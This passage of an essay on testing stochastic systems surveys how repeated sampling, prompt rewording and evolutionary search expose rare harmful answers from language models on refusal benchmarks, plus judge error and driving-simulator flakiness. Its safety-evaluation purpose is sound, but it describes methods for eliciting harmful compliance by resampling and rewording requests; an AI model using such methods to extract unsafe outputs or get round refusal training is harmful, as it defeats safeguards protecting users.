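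Graded scores help if the system tends to come close to failing before it fails. A traffic simulator can give a higher score when two cars pass within a meter of each other, even if they don't crash, and this can guide the search toward a crash. Graded scores don't help with B because its other 99 answers are correct.

Ties at zero are common in real tests. Broadwater and Broadwater ran each of the 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times on Google's small model Gemma 3n E4B. Only 84 prompts produced a failure, which left 5,610 tied at zero. In a separate test with 150 runs per prompt, 214 of those 5,610 produced at least one failure. Some of these failures may be errors by the judge, which agreed with a human grader on 80 percent of a sample of 200 answers. Still, a genetic algorithm that used the first five runs as fitness would have scored the 214 the same as the other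 5,396.

The overall share of unsafe answers did not reveal the problem, because it was 0.63 percent in both tests. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, the share was 7.50 percent with five runs per prompt and 7.54 percent with 150, while the number of prompts observed to fail rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt produce 28,470 answers in total, which is enough for a good estimate of the overall rate, but each prompt's score is still based on only five answers.

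Even after many test runs, most candidates may remain tied. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid robot, saved at different stages of training, to find the one that fell least often. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. Random testing had still not identified the best versions after 500,000 episodes. They also rejected the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding rare events, because it repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the cases that scored highest, and a pass-or-fail score gives it almost no guidance until it has found many failures.

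Searches that train a language model to write the test inputs have the same difficulty. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the speaker describes such a search for very rare behaviors, including a case where a model encouraged a simulated depressed user to self-harm. The training signal was sparse because the behaviors seldom appeared, so the researchers had to devise a smoother one.

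### Why medians and trimmed means are worse here

A tester worried about noisy scores might replace the mean with an estimate less sensitive to extreme values. Bian and colleagues describe this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad observations that can make an estimate infinitely wrong. It is close to 0 for the mean, because one huge error is enough, and 0.5 for the median. B's failures are the extreme values here, so the median hides them.

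Taking the median of more runs makes B harder to notice. A single run of B scores 1.0 once in 100 tries. The median of three runs is 1.0 only if at least two of them fail, which happens about once in 3,400 tries. The median of five runs is 1.0 about once in 100,000 tries. Raising the severity of a lethal dose from 1 to 100 does not change these rates.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If it drops the highest and lowest of ten scores, a single lethal dose has no effect on the result, and B scores above 0 only when it fails at least twice. That happens in 0.4 percent of batches, whereas the ordinary mean is above 0 in 10 percent. With 100 runs and the same share of trimming, B would have to fail at least 11 times, although it fails only once on average. Trimming makes sense when rare high scores are mostly mistakes by the judge, but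 here it removes the result that the tester wants.

### When the mean is the right fitness

The weighting problem disappears if each run is scored only on whether it failed. Suppose a run counts as a failure when it scores at least 0.75, the threshold that Angell and colleagues use. A then never fails and has a mean of 0, so B ranks above it with a mean that is still 0.01. The mean now estimates p, the quantity a developer looking for reliable failures wants to maximize. The sampling problem remains, because ten runs usually won't distinguish B from A or C.

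Averaging ten runs per candidate gives a much better ranking than a single run when a developer wants inputs that fail reliably. Suppose one candidate fails in 90 percent of runs and another in 60 percent. With one run each, the first scores higher only 36 percent of the time, and the two usually tie. With ten runs each, the first has the higher mean 92 percent of the time, and the second has it 3 percent of the time.

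Uesato and colleagues give a more general reason to rank candidates by p. They consider a tester who can choose any input for each run and stops at the first failure. If the tester knew every input's failure probability, the fastest strategy on average would be to run the input with the highest probability repeatedly.

They leave the proof to the reader, but it is short. Let p* be the highest failure probability of any input. Whatever input the tester chooses, each run has at least a 1 − p* chance of showing no failure, so the chance of finding nothing in n runs is at least (1 − p*)ⁿ. Repeating an input with failure probability p* achieves this minimum for every n, so no other strategy finds a failure sooner on average than this one, which takes an expected 1/p* runs.

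In practice, the tester has to estimate these probabilities. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them, using data from earlier versions of the robot that fell more often. Their search drew a set of random starting poses, ran the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, and repeated with new poses until the robot fell. It needed a median of 33 episodes across five versions of the robot, compared with 110,000 for random testing. On a simulated driving task, it needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

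A search guided by failure probability can therefore find very rare inputs. The figure of 33 episodes implies that about 3 percent of runs from the chosen poses led to a fall. Each pose may have caused a fall in a few percent of its runs, or a few poses may have caused one almost every time and the rest never. If every pose had a 3 percent chance of causing a fall, ten runs from any one pose would show no fall 74 percent of the time. Averaging ten runs per pose would then miss most of these poses, although the search found a fall quickly by trying a new pose after each run.

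## How often do AI systems fail only rarely on the same input?

Question B, which gets a lethal answer once in a hundred runs, is an invented example. Averaging hides a lot if many real inputs behave like B, but little in practice if systems nearly always handle a given input the same way. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have to run the same inputs far more often than an ordinary test does. Several have now done so, mostly with language models and requests the models should refuse.

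### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues took the most samples per input. They gave five open models each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, in plain wording without any tricks to get around a model's safety training. They also collected one greedy (temperature 0) answer to each request. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. Its middle column comes from a smaller check of three of the models on 100 of the requests.

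| Model | One greedy answer | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | – | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | – | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a test with one greedy answer per request would flag 5 of 313 requests, while 10,000 runs per request flag about 232. The share flagged rises from 11 percent after 100 runs to 74 percent after 10,000, which suggests that for roughly six requests in ten, the first harmful answer came between the 100th and the 10,000th run. The model therefore fails only rarely on most of the requests where it can fail, and ten runs of each would usually produce no harmful answer.

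The models' ranking also changes with the number of runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. With 100 runs, Llama looks safer, but after 1,000 runs it has failed on more requests than Qwen. Apparently, Qwen has more requests on which it fails fairly often, and Llama has more on which it fails very rarely. A developer trying to reduce common failures might therefore choose a different model than a reviewer looking for any request that can cause a failure.

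Part of the rise from the first column to the last may come from the higher temperature, but the rise from 100 to 10,000 runs can't. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry with this many runs. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of safe requests at least once over 10,000 runs. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because 82 percent of the requests were never flagged, but it may have been less accurate on other models' answers.

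Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with four open models and four sets of harmful requests. On average, 45 percent of requests drew an unsafe answer within 16 runs, 70 percent within 64, and over 96 percent within 1,024. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least 98 percent of the requests in every set drew one within 1,024 runs, whereas Angell and colleagues reached only 63.9 percent with ten times as many runs. The figures evidently depend heavily on the choice of requests, and probably on how strict the judge is.

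Testers who use only greedy answers see none of this. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue against making language models deterministic and warn that a single repeatable run understates the risk of rare but dangerous answers. The counts above support this warning.

### Twice as many failing prompts at the same failure rate

Broadwater and Broadwater ran each AIRBench prompt 5 times and then 150 times at a temperature of 0.2, numbers of runs that more testers could manage. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of prompts seen to fail rose from 771 with 5 runs to 1,554 with 150, while the overall failure rate stayed near 7.5 percent.

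The 150 runs did not include the first five, so they also serve as a check on the short test. Of the 771 prompts that failed the short test, 764 failed again. Of the 4,923 that passed it, 790 (16 percent) now failed at least once. For Gemma 3n E4B, a pass in the short test was more reliable, since only 3.8 percent of the prompts that passed failed later. A failure was less reliable, since 8 of the 84 prompts that failed had no failures in the 150 new runs. In those eight cases, the first failure was either a rare one caught by chance or a mistake.

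In the short test, 7.5 percent of Qwen's 28,470 answers were unsafe, or about 2,135, so the 771 prompts that failed at least once did so in nearly three of their five runs on average. A developer looking for faults that recur reliably would have found many with five runs per prompt. The prompts that the short test missed add little to the total number of unsafe answers, but they are about as numerous as the prompts it caught.

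The researchers also ran Qwen on the StrongREJECT requests, 25 times each. It had failed on 36 of the 313 requests after 5 runs and on 57 after 25 runs. When they added a short standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, these counts fell to 4 and 6. A count of rare failures therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and settings, and testing without the product's instructions may reveal many failures that its users would never see.

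### Do similar prompts fail alike?

If prompts with hidden failures resemble prompts that fail openly, a search can use the failures it has observed to decide which prompts to test further. Broadwater and Broadwater tested this by training a model made of many small decision trees to predict failures. It learned only from the five-run results. Its inputs were simple text features, such as length and readability, and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt's meaning. The researchers scored each prompt with a version of the model trained on no other prompt with the same intent, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing near-copies.

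They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs. For Qwen, the top tenth contained 493 prompts, and 201 of them (41 percent) failed in the 150-run test. That rate was 2.54 times the average for all prompts that had passed the five runs. Testing 493 of these prompts at random would have taken the same number of runs and found about 79 that failed. For Gemma, the failure rate in the top tenth was 1.87 times the average.

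The trained model was hardly necessary, since ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest ones that had already failed gave 2.40 times the average for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. This is some evidence that similar candidates have similar true scores, as implicit averaging assumes. But this holds only on average, and three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt often changed its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. They then estimated each version's failure probability by importance sampling, which measures rare outcomes with fewer runs. In one case, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised the probability for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02 percent to 45 percent.

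The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers ran the original requests and their worst rewordings 100 times each. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once on 11 percent of requests with the original wording and 61 percent with the worst rewording.

This makes an evolutionary search look more promising than it did in the example where a mutation doubled B's failure probability from 1 to 2 percent. Ten runs can hardly detect that doubling, but they will almost certainly detect a jump from 0.02 to 45 percent. The difficulty is keeping the original request in the population until a mutation produces the better wording, since ten runs of the original would show no failure 99.8 percent of the time.

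### Why three runs can be enough for a label

One study of refusals seems to point the other way. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then checked how often the majority label in a random subset of the 20 answers matched the majority label of all 20. A single answer matched for 92.5 percent of requests, three for 95.1 percent and ten for 97.8 percent.

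The study first appeared in December 2025, and the revised version of October 2026 also reports results for each temperature. One answer is right 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3 percent at 1.0, where using three answers raises the figure to 94.8 percent. Larsen now recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if a test mixes temperatures.

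These numbers don't conflict with the need for thousands of runs, because a majority label and the existence of a rare failure are different quantities. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability p, below one-half, and otherwise refuses. The majority of three answers gives the wrong label only if at least two of them comply, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The chance that at least one of the three complies is 1 − (1 − p)³.

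| Probability of compliance, p | Three runs give the right majority label | Three runs show at least one compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64.8% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 27.1% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9997% | 0.3% |

Rarer failures are harder to observe, even though they make the correct label easier to assign. High agreement on labels is therefore not evidence that rare failures are absent.

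Even Larsen's full set of 20 answers would miss most of these rare failures. A request with a 1 percent chance of compliance has an 82 percent chance of getting 20 refusals in a row, and would then count as perfectly stable. The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because each small sample is drawn from the same answers that define the correct label. At a fixed temperature there are only five such answers, so any three that agree automatically match the correct label.

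Larsen's data are more useful for measuring how often behavior visibly varies. Between 18 and 28 percent of requests, depending on the model, changed label at least once in 20 runs. The detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of the 112 requests that involved copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Labels seem to vary most where it is unclear whether the request is harmful, which makes many of the changes less alarming.

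The share of requests with a change also depends on the judge's categories. It averages 24.9 percent, but falls to 17.8 percent if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4 percent if it counts as refusal. Some of the remaining changes come from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

Larsen also calculated how many attempts a user would need to get a model to comply. The median was two among the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one compliance in 20 runs. A search with modest averaging would find failures this frequent. But 20 runs would miss most of the requests on which compliance takes hundreds of attempts, and including those would raise the median.

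### A stress test with a puzzling result

Engineers stress-test electronics by raising the temperature or voltage so that faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this idea to language models by running prompts repeatedly and raising the sampling temperature. Broadwater, one of the two researchers behind the later AIRBench study, tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 90 AIRBench prompts. At temperature 0, a short test ran each prompt 3 times and a long test ran each 100 times.

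Two models with nearly the same score in the short test can fail at very different rates in the long test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 in the short test and Gemma 3n E4B scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. In the long test, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8 percent of runs and Gemma in 19.5 percent.

The number of runs can't explain this contrast. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature, so apart from chance, they should give the same average score. On Broadwater's scale, a safe answer scores 1, an answer that doesn't clearly refuse scores 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scores 0. Scored this way, the answers in the long test average about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. The short test's averages differ from these by 0.07 and 0.10, which is too much to be chance with 270 answers per model, so something else must have differed between the tests. The result also conflicts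 with Broadwater and Broadwater's own finding that the overall failure rate hardly changes between 5 and 150 runs.

The gap between the two models depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent answers, while most of Gemma's were answers that didn't clearly refuse. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if both kinds count, 11.4 times if incoherent answers don't count, and 4.2 times if only harmful answers count.

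Raising the temperature does not reliably bring out failures sooner, and it also changes the system under test. In a preliminary test of Gemma, the failure rate rose from about 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter version of the study, reports that harmful answers occurred at every temperature. But for GPT-OSS, the failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to 3 percent at 0.8.

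### Driving simulators

Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are in five combinations of a driving system and a simulator. They generated random traffic scenarios and ran each one several times.

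Depending on the combination, 4 to 68 percent of the scenarios had notable variation in their fitness values, such as the smallest distance between two cars, and 1 to 74 percent changed from pass to fail or back. The second percentage can be higher because a change too small to count as notable can still reverse the result when the value is near the threshold. The lowest rates came from a setup that tested only whether the car stayed in its lane.

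Amini and colleagues then compared a random search that ran each scenario once with one that ran each scenario several times and kept the worst result. The search with repeats found between 12 and 888 more failures. Some increase was to be expected, since each scenario had several chances to fail, but the larger figures show that a search can miss many failures when it runs each scenario only once.

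Not all of these failures would matter on a real road. In one scenario, the car avoids a cyclist in one run and hits the cyclist in another, and both runs look realistic. In a second scenario, the car behaves normally in one run, but in a later run it leaves the road for no apparent reason and crashes into a building. The rates also don't show how rare the failures are, because a scenario counts as flaky whether it fails in half its runs or in one out of a hundred.

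Flakiness depends heavily on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3 percent of their scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, one of the two simulators Amini and colleagues used, but none were in the MetaDrive simulator. With a fully repeatable simulator and driving system, each scenario either always fails or never does, so a tester gains nothing by running it twice.

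### Which systems have had this kind of test

Apart from GPT-4o, all the language models in these studies are open models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer, and none is close to the strongest models now in use. Larsen leaves open whether larger models' responses to the same input vary as much. Better safety training could remove rare failures, or it could make frequent failures rare and so harder to find.

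The range of prompts is just as narrow. Nearly all request something harmful, so the model has to decide whether to refuse. Angell and colleagues also included two sets of 20 harmless questions, one designed to elicit flattery and the other made-up answers. They chose leading questions because typical harmless questions produce such answers too rarely to measure by plain repetition. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about cases like the paracetamol question, where an ordinary request very occasionally gets a dangerous answer.

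The language-model studies also used single questions and answers rather than agents that take many steps. Angell and colleagues left out conversations and models that reason before answering because of the computing power required.

By the rule of three, a prompt with no failures in 150 runs could still fail up to 2 percent of the time, and even one with none in 10,000 runs could fail up to 0.03 percent of the time.

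## Is a single extreme score an error or a real failure?

A clean batch of runs can hide a rare failure, but a single extreme score can also be hard to interpret. If one run of a candidate gets a very high severity score and the next ten get 0, the system may have failed in a way it rarely does, or the judge or the simulator may have made a mistake. Engineers who use genetic algorithms for design usually attribute such a score to luck and re-evaluate the candidate until the luck averages out. That works for design, but a tester who does the same can miss real failures.

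### Lucky scores

Luck matters because a search selects the designs with the highest scores. Suppose 100 designs all have a true fitness of 50, and each evaluation adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 100 scores will be about 75 on average. If the winner is evaluated again, its expected score is 50, because its true fitness is the same as the others'. Averaging ten evaluations of every design would lower the expected winning score to about 58.

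Researchers have studied the effect particularly in quality-diversity search, a relative of the genetic algorithm that looks for many good solutions of different kinds. Its most widely used form, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates by their behavior into the cells of a grid and keeps the best candidate found in each cell. This collection is called the archive. MAP-Elites mutates members of the archive to produce new candidates. A new candidate enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.

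MAP-Elites does not re-evaluate the candidates in its archive, so one that scored well by luck keeps its cell until another scores higher. A lucky evaluation can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call the resulting archive "illusory" in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured how much of an archive is illusory. They evaluated every member another 512 times, built a corrected archive from each member's median fitness and median behavior, and used that archive's total fitness as the corrected score. On one of their four simulated robot tasks, plain MAP-Elites had a lower corrected score than a version that generated every candidate at random. MAP-Elites keeps producing similar candidates, which gives each type many chances at a lucky score.

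The researchers were surprised that evaluating every newcomer several times and admitting it on its mean did not work well. With the smallest budget, 256 evaluations per generation, it did worse than evaluating each newcomer once. On two of the tasks, it also filled fewer cells. Flageat and Cully suggest that heavy sampling before admission held back exploration. A controller that is only beginning to walk falls often and has a poor mean, but a mutation might turn it into a good walker. Repeated evaluation also means that fewer newcomers can be tested within the same budget.

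Admitting candidates on one evaluation and checking them later worked better. Two of their algorithms re-evaluate the whole archive in every generation, and on the hardest task they outperformed all the others once the evaluation budget was large enough to run them. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reserves a fixed quarter of its evaluations, 32 out of 128, for checking candidates already in the archive, and uses the other 96 for new candidates. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so one with an unlucky score can stay and be evaluated again.

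Lucky scores also mislead searches that involve language models. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved small pipelines in which language models write a program, test it and try to repair it. Each generation had 20 pipelines, and each pipeline attempted the same 25 programming problems once. The best pipeline from one search solved 21 of the 25, or 84 percent. Over five runs of the full benchmark of 164 problems, it solved an average of 98.2, or 60 percent. A pipeline with a 60 percent chance on every problem would solve at least 21 out of 25 about 1 percent of the time. If all 20 pipelines were that good, at least one would score that high in about one generation in six.

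McAndrews's main result is a different comparison, between a single run of the full benchmark and the mean of five runs. For four setups, the mean was 5 to 7 percent lower than the single-run score. The best evolved pipeline, for example, fell from 106 problems to 98.2. McAndrews argues that single evaluations led to the selection of lucky pipelines, and recommends averaging three to five runs of each pipeline or using temperature 0.

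The advice is reasonable for a designer, but selection can't fully explain the 5 to 7 percent gap. The single full run was separate from the scores that guided the search, so it should have scored below the five-run mean about as often as above it. In all four setups it scored above the mean, even for a plain language model that no search had selected, so something else probably raised the single-run scores. The evidence for temperature 0 is also weak, since the one search that used it produced the weakest of the three final pipelines, which averaged 89.8 problems when it ran at its own evolved temperatures.

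### What a designer wants and what a tester wants

A robot that walks well once and then falls over is no use to its designer, so Grillotti and colleagues make repeatability an explicit goal. Their algorithm maximizes both a solution's expected fitness and the probability that the solution's behavior matches its cell's description.

For a tester looking for severe failures, one correctly judged run proves that the failure can happen. If the pharmacy's chatbot has answered a question with a lethal dose even once, p for that question is above zero, however many correct answers follow. The correction that Flageat and Cully use would hide such a failure. Question B gets a lethal answer in 1 percent of runs, so the median of 512 new runs would almost certainly be 0, and the corrected archive would show B as harmless.

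A single failure is only weak evidence of p, the probability that a candidate fails on a given run. Suppose a search runs 1,000 candidates ten times each, and every candidate fails in 0.1 percent of runs. About ten candidates will show a failure, and each will appear to fail 10 percent of the time, which is a hundred times the true rate. The failures are real, but the 10 percent estimate is too high because the search picked out the candidates that happened to fail. The tester should keep these candidates and estimate p using only new runs.

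Variation in the tested system is therefore part of what the tester measures, while variation in the judge is error. Variation in the environment can be either, depending on whether it reflects real traffic or a simulator mistake.

### How many alarms are the judge's mistakes?

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs. Over 100 runs, a harmless candidate then has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one flag, the same as question B's chance of showing a real failure. A search that kept every candidate with at least one flag would keep about 634 of every 1,000 harmless ones.

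Asking for a second judgment of the same transcript removes most of these false alarms, provided the two judgments err independently. Both then flag a harmless run with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 runs. Over 100 runs, the chance of a false alarm falls to

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%,

which leaves about ten of the 1,000 candidates. The extra work is small, because only flagged transcripts need the second judgment.

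Requiring two judgments to confirm a failure makes the tester miss more real ones. If a judge recognizes a lethal answer 90 percent of the time, two independent judgments will both be correct 81 percent of the time. A majority of three would be correct for 97 percent of lethal answers and raise a false alarm for 3 percent of harmless candidates, but every transcript would need at least two judgments.

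False alarms make up a larger share of flags as failures become rarer. In 10,000 runs of question B, the chatbot gives about 100 lethal answers. Judging each run once flags about 90 of them, along with 99 correct answers, so slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. If the chatbot gave a lethal answer only once in 1,000 runs, about 100 of 109 flags would be wrong.

In principle, a tester can correct for this. If h is the share of real failures that the judge flags and a is its false-alarm rate, then

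share of runs flagged = p × h + (1 − p) × a,

and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − a) / (h − a).

The correction depends on knowing a precisely. Suppose p is 0.1 percent, h is 90 percent and a is 1 percent, but the tester believes that a is 0.5 percent. The formula then gives an estimate for p of about 0.66 percent, nearly seven times the true value.

False-alarm rates around 1 percent are realistic. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic judges on the same answers to harmful requests. One of the researchers labeled 1,040 of the answers by hand, 48 of them as harmful. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

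| Judge | Harmless answers flagged, of 992 | Harmful answers missed, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 27 (2.7%) | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 (2.0%) | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 (0.6%) | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 (4.5%) | 35 |

If errors were independent, even an error rate of 0.6 percent would give a harmless candidate a 45 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 100 runs.

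But judges' errors are often systematic. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 answers from one of the two tested models, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool processes only the answer, and Wan and colleagues found that it flags refusals that mention bombs. If a prompt always leads to such a refusal, the tool might flag all 100 runs, and rechecking them with the same tool would only repeat the mistake.

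A search guided by such a judge could breed prompts that the tested model refuses. Shelar and Desell's search, which took its severity scores from OpenAI's moderation model, had some protection because it cut refusals' scores by 15 percent. But a refusal rated 0.9 would still have a fitness of 0.765 and rank ahead of a harmful answer rated 0.7.

A judge that flags 1 percent of harmless transcripts may be making random errors or misreading the same transcripts every time, and its average false-alarm rate is the same in both cases. A second judgment removes 99 percent of the false alarms if every harmless transcript has a 1 percent chance of being flagged each time, but none if one harmless transcript in 100 misleads the judge every time. To tell which kind of error a judge makes, a tester can collect flagged transcripts that a person considers harmless, submit them to the judge again and count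 how many are flagged again.

A different judge may catch a systematic error, but requiring every judge to agree would discard most of the real failures. The eight judges in the comparison unanimously flagged only 10 of the 1,040 answers, and at most 9 of those were among the 48 that the researcher labeled harmful. Some disagreements came from different ideas of harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. Disagreement between judges is therefore better used to choose which transcripts a person should read than to delete candidates automatically.

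### Average the judgments, but keep the runs separate

A tester runs each candidate several times and can have each run's transcript judged more than once. The tester should average the judgments of one transcript, because differences among them come from the judge's errors. Scores for different transcripts can also differ because the system behaved differently, so the tester should keep them separate.

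Suppose we run each of two questions through the pharmacy's chatbot ten times, and a judge scores every transcript three times. For the first question, one answer contains a lethal dose, and the judge scores that answer 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The other nine answers are correct and always score 0. For the second question, all ten answers are correct, but the judge makes one mistake on each of three answers, giving them 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. All its other scores for that question are 0.

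| | Real failure in one run | Three isolated mistakes by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 30 judgments | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Highest mean for one transcript | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Highest median for one transcript | 0.9 | 0 |

Averaging all the scores together makes a judging error look the same as a real failure. Averaging the judgments of each transcript separately helps distinguish the two, and taking the median of those judgments helps more, because an isolated high score among judgments of the same transcript is usually a mistake. The median was a poor choice across runs because it hid rare failures.

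More judgments of each transcript shrink only the judge's random error. Averaging over runs also shrinks the variation that the tester wants to see.

During a search, judging each transcript once is usually enough to find those that need more attention. The tester can then rerun the judge on the high-scoring ones and ask a person to read those that still score high. A small random sample of low-scoring transcripts is also worth reading, because rejudging the high-scoring ones never reveals failures the judge missed.

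Once a person has confirmed a failure, the tester can run the candidate again to estimate p. If 300 new runs produce three failures, the estimate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. If they produce none, p is probably below 1 percent, but the original transcript still proves that the failure can happen. If the tester dropped every candidate that didn't fail again in ten new runs, they would drop question B nine times out of ten.

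### When the simulator is at fault

A crash in a transcript may have happened only because the simulator is faulty. Judging the transcript again won't reveal this, because the judge is right about what happened in the simulation. Rerunning the test in the same simulator may just reproduce the fault.

One remedy is to use several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) built a genetic algorithm called MultiSim that looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system leaves its lane. It runs every road in two simulators and measures how far the car strays from the center of the lane in each. The search favors roads where both deviations are large and similar. It also favors roads unlike those it has already tried.

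The researchers then took a sample of the failing roads and ran each one five times in a third simulator. They called a failure valid only if the car failed all five times. Across three driving systems, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47 percent for searches that used one simulator. Another method, which searched in two simulators separately and then combined the results, reached 65 percent.

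The comparison with a single simulator is somewhat uneven because those failures had to recur in all five runs on each of two other simulators, or ten runs instead of five. The choice of simulators also matters a lot, and the same pair produced 99 percent valid failures for one driving system but 25 percent for another.

For a tester looking for rare failures, both the search and the validation are too strict. Suppose a car leaves a certain road in 10 percent of runs in every simulator. One run in each of two simulators would show two failures only 1 percent of the time and a disagreement 18 percent of the time, although the simulators behave identically. The search would usually not pursue this road, and the chance of five failures in a row during validation is one in 100,000. Even a road that causes failures in 90 percent of runs would pass validation only 59 percent of the time. A fairer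 check would run the car on the road many times in each simulator and compare the failure rates.

Filtering by agreement can also remove real failures that only the better simulator reproduces. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) considers a fast, simple simulator alongside a slow, realistic one. A search that relies on the simple simulator wastes effort on spurious failures that only that simulator shows. It also misses real failures that only the realistic one shows, and the researchers regard missing these as the more serious error.

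SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a realistic one will agree on a scenario. It uses the fast simulator when agreement is likely and the realistic one otherwise. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the realistic simulator, with 31 percent fewer realistic simulations. The failures counted were confirmed only by the realistic simulator, so an error in that simulator would go unnoticed.

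### Shrinking an input that fails only sometimes

Once a tester has confirmed a failure, a developer needs to find its cause, which can be difficult if the input is a whole day of elevator traffic and the failure appears in only some runs. Delta debugging is a standard way to shorten a failing input. It removes part of the input, runs what is left, and continues with the shorter version if the failure remains. Otherwise, it puts some of the removed part back.

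With a stochastic system, one run can't show whether removing part of an input affected the failure. The method in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) therefore runs each shortened input 30 times by default. It first groups the original input's failures by type and selects one type as the target. It then accepts a shorter input that passes two checks.

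The first check compares how often the original and shorter inputs cause the target failure. The odds of failure for the original may be at most 1.68 times the odds for the shorter one. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, for example, the shorter input must fail in at least 12 of 30. The second check uses a rank test to see whether the failures differ detectably in characteristics such as where a robot left its track.

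Checking every version 30 times is slow, so a faster variant continues shortening the input after a single run that resembles the original failure. It does the 30 runs later and returns to an earlier version if the shortened input doesn't pass.

Valle and colleagues tested the method on an elevator dispatching system, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by an AI model. The shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals did, and in three of the six elevator tests they reproduced it every time. The researchers suggest that in a shorter run, fewer random events can divert the system before it reaches the failure, but they did not test this explanation separately. The acceptance rule may also contribute, because it limits how far the failure rate can fall but not how far it can rise.

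Using too few runs per check can produce inputs that don't reliably reproduce the failure. On one of the wheeled robot's circuits, the final inputs reproduced the failure 56 percent of the time with 10 runs per check and 100 percent of the time with 30. Using 40 runs took longer and did not consistently improve the results.

Shortening an input can turn an occasional failure into one that a developer can easily study. But the shorter input is a new candidate with its own p, so a tester who wants to know how often users will meet the failure still needs the p of the original input.

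The method is less suitable for tail failures. By default, it targets the most frequent type of failure, so a tester would have to select a rare one by hand. Thirty runs are also too few. If a failure is as rare as question B's, the original input will usually produce no failures in 30 runs, which leaves nothing to compare. If it does produce one, a shorter input with the same p will usually produce none, and the method will wrongly reject the shorter input.

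With 300 runs per check, the tester would usually see at least one failure. But shortening an input of 1,000 events by repeated halving takes about ten checks, or 3,000 runs, and comparisons between counts of two or three failures would still be unreliable. Delta debugging therefore works best once the tester has a version of the input that fails fairly often. Valle and colleagues think it could also shorten prompts and conversation histories, but they have not tried it on chatbots.

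## Which scores make the search favour rare, severe failures?

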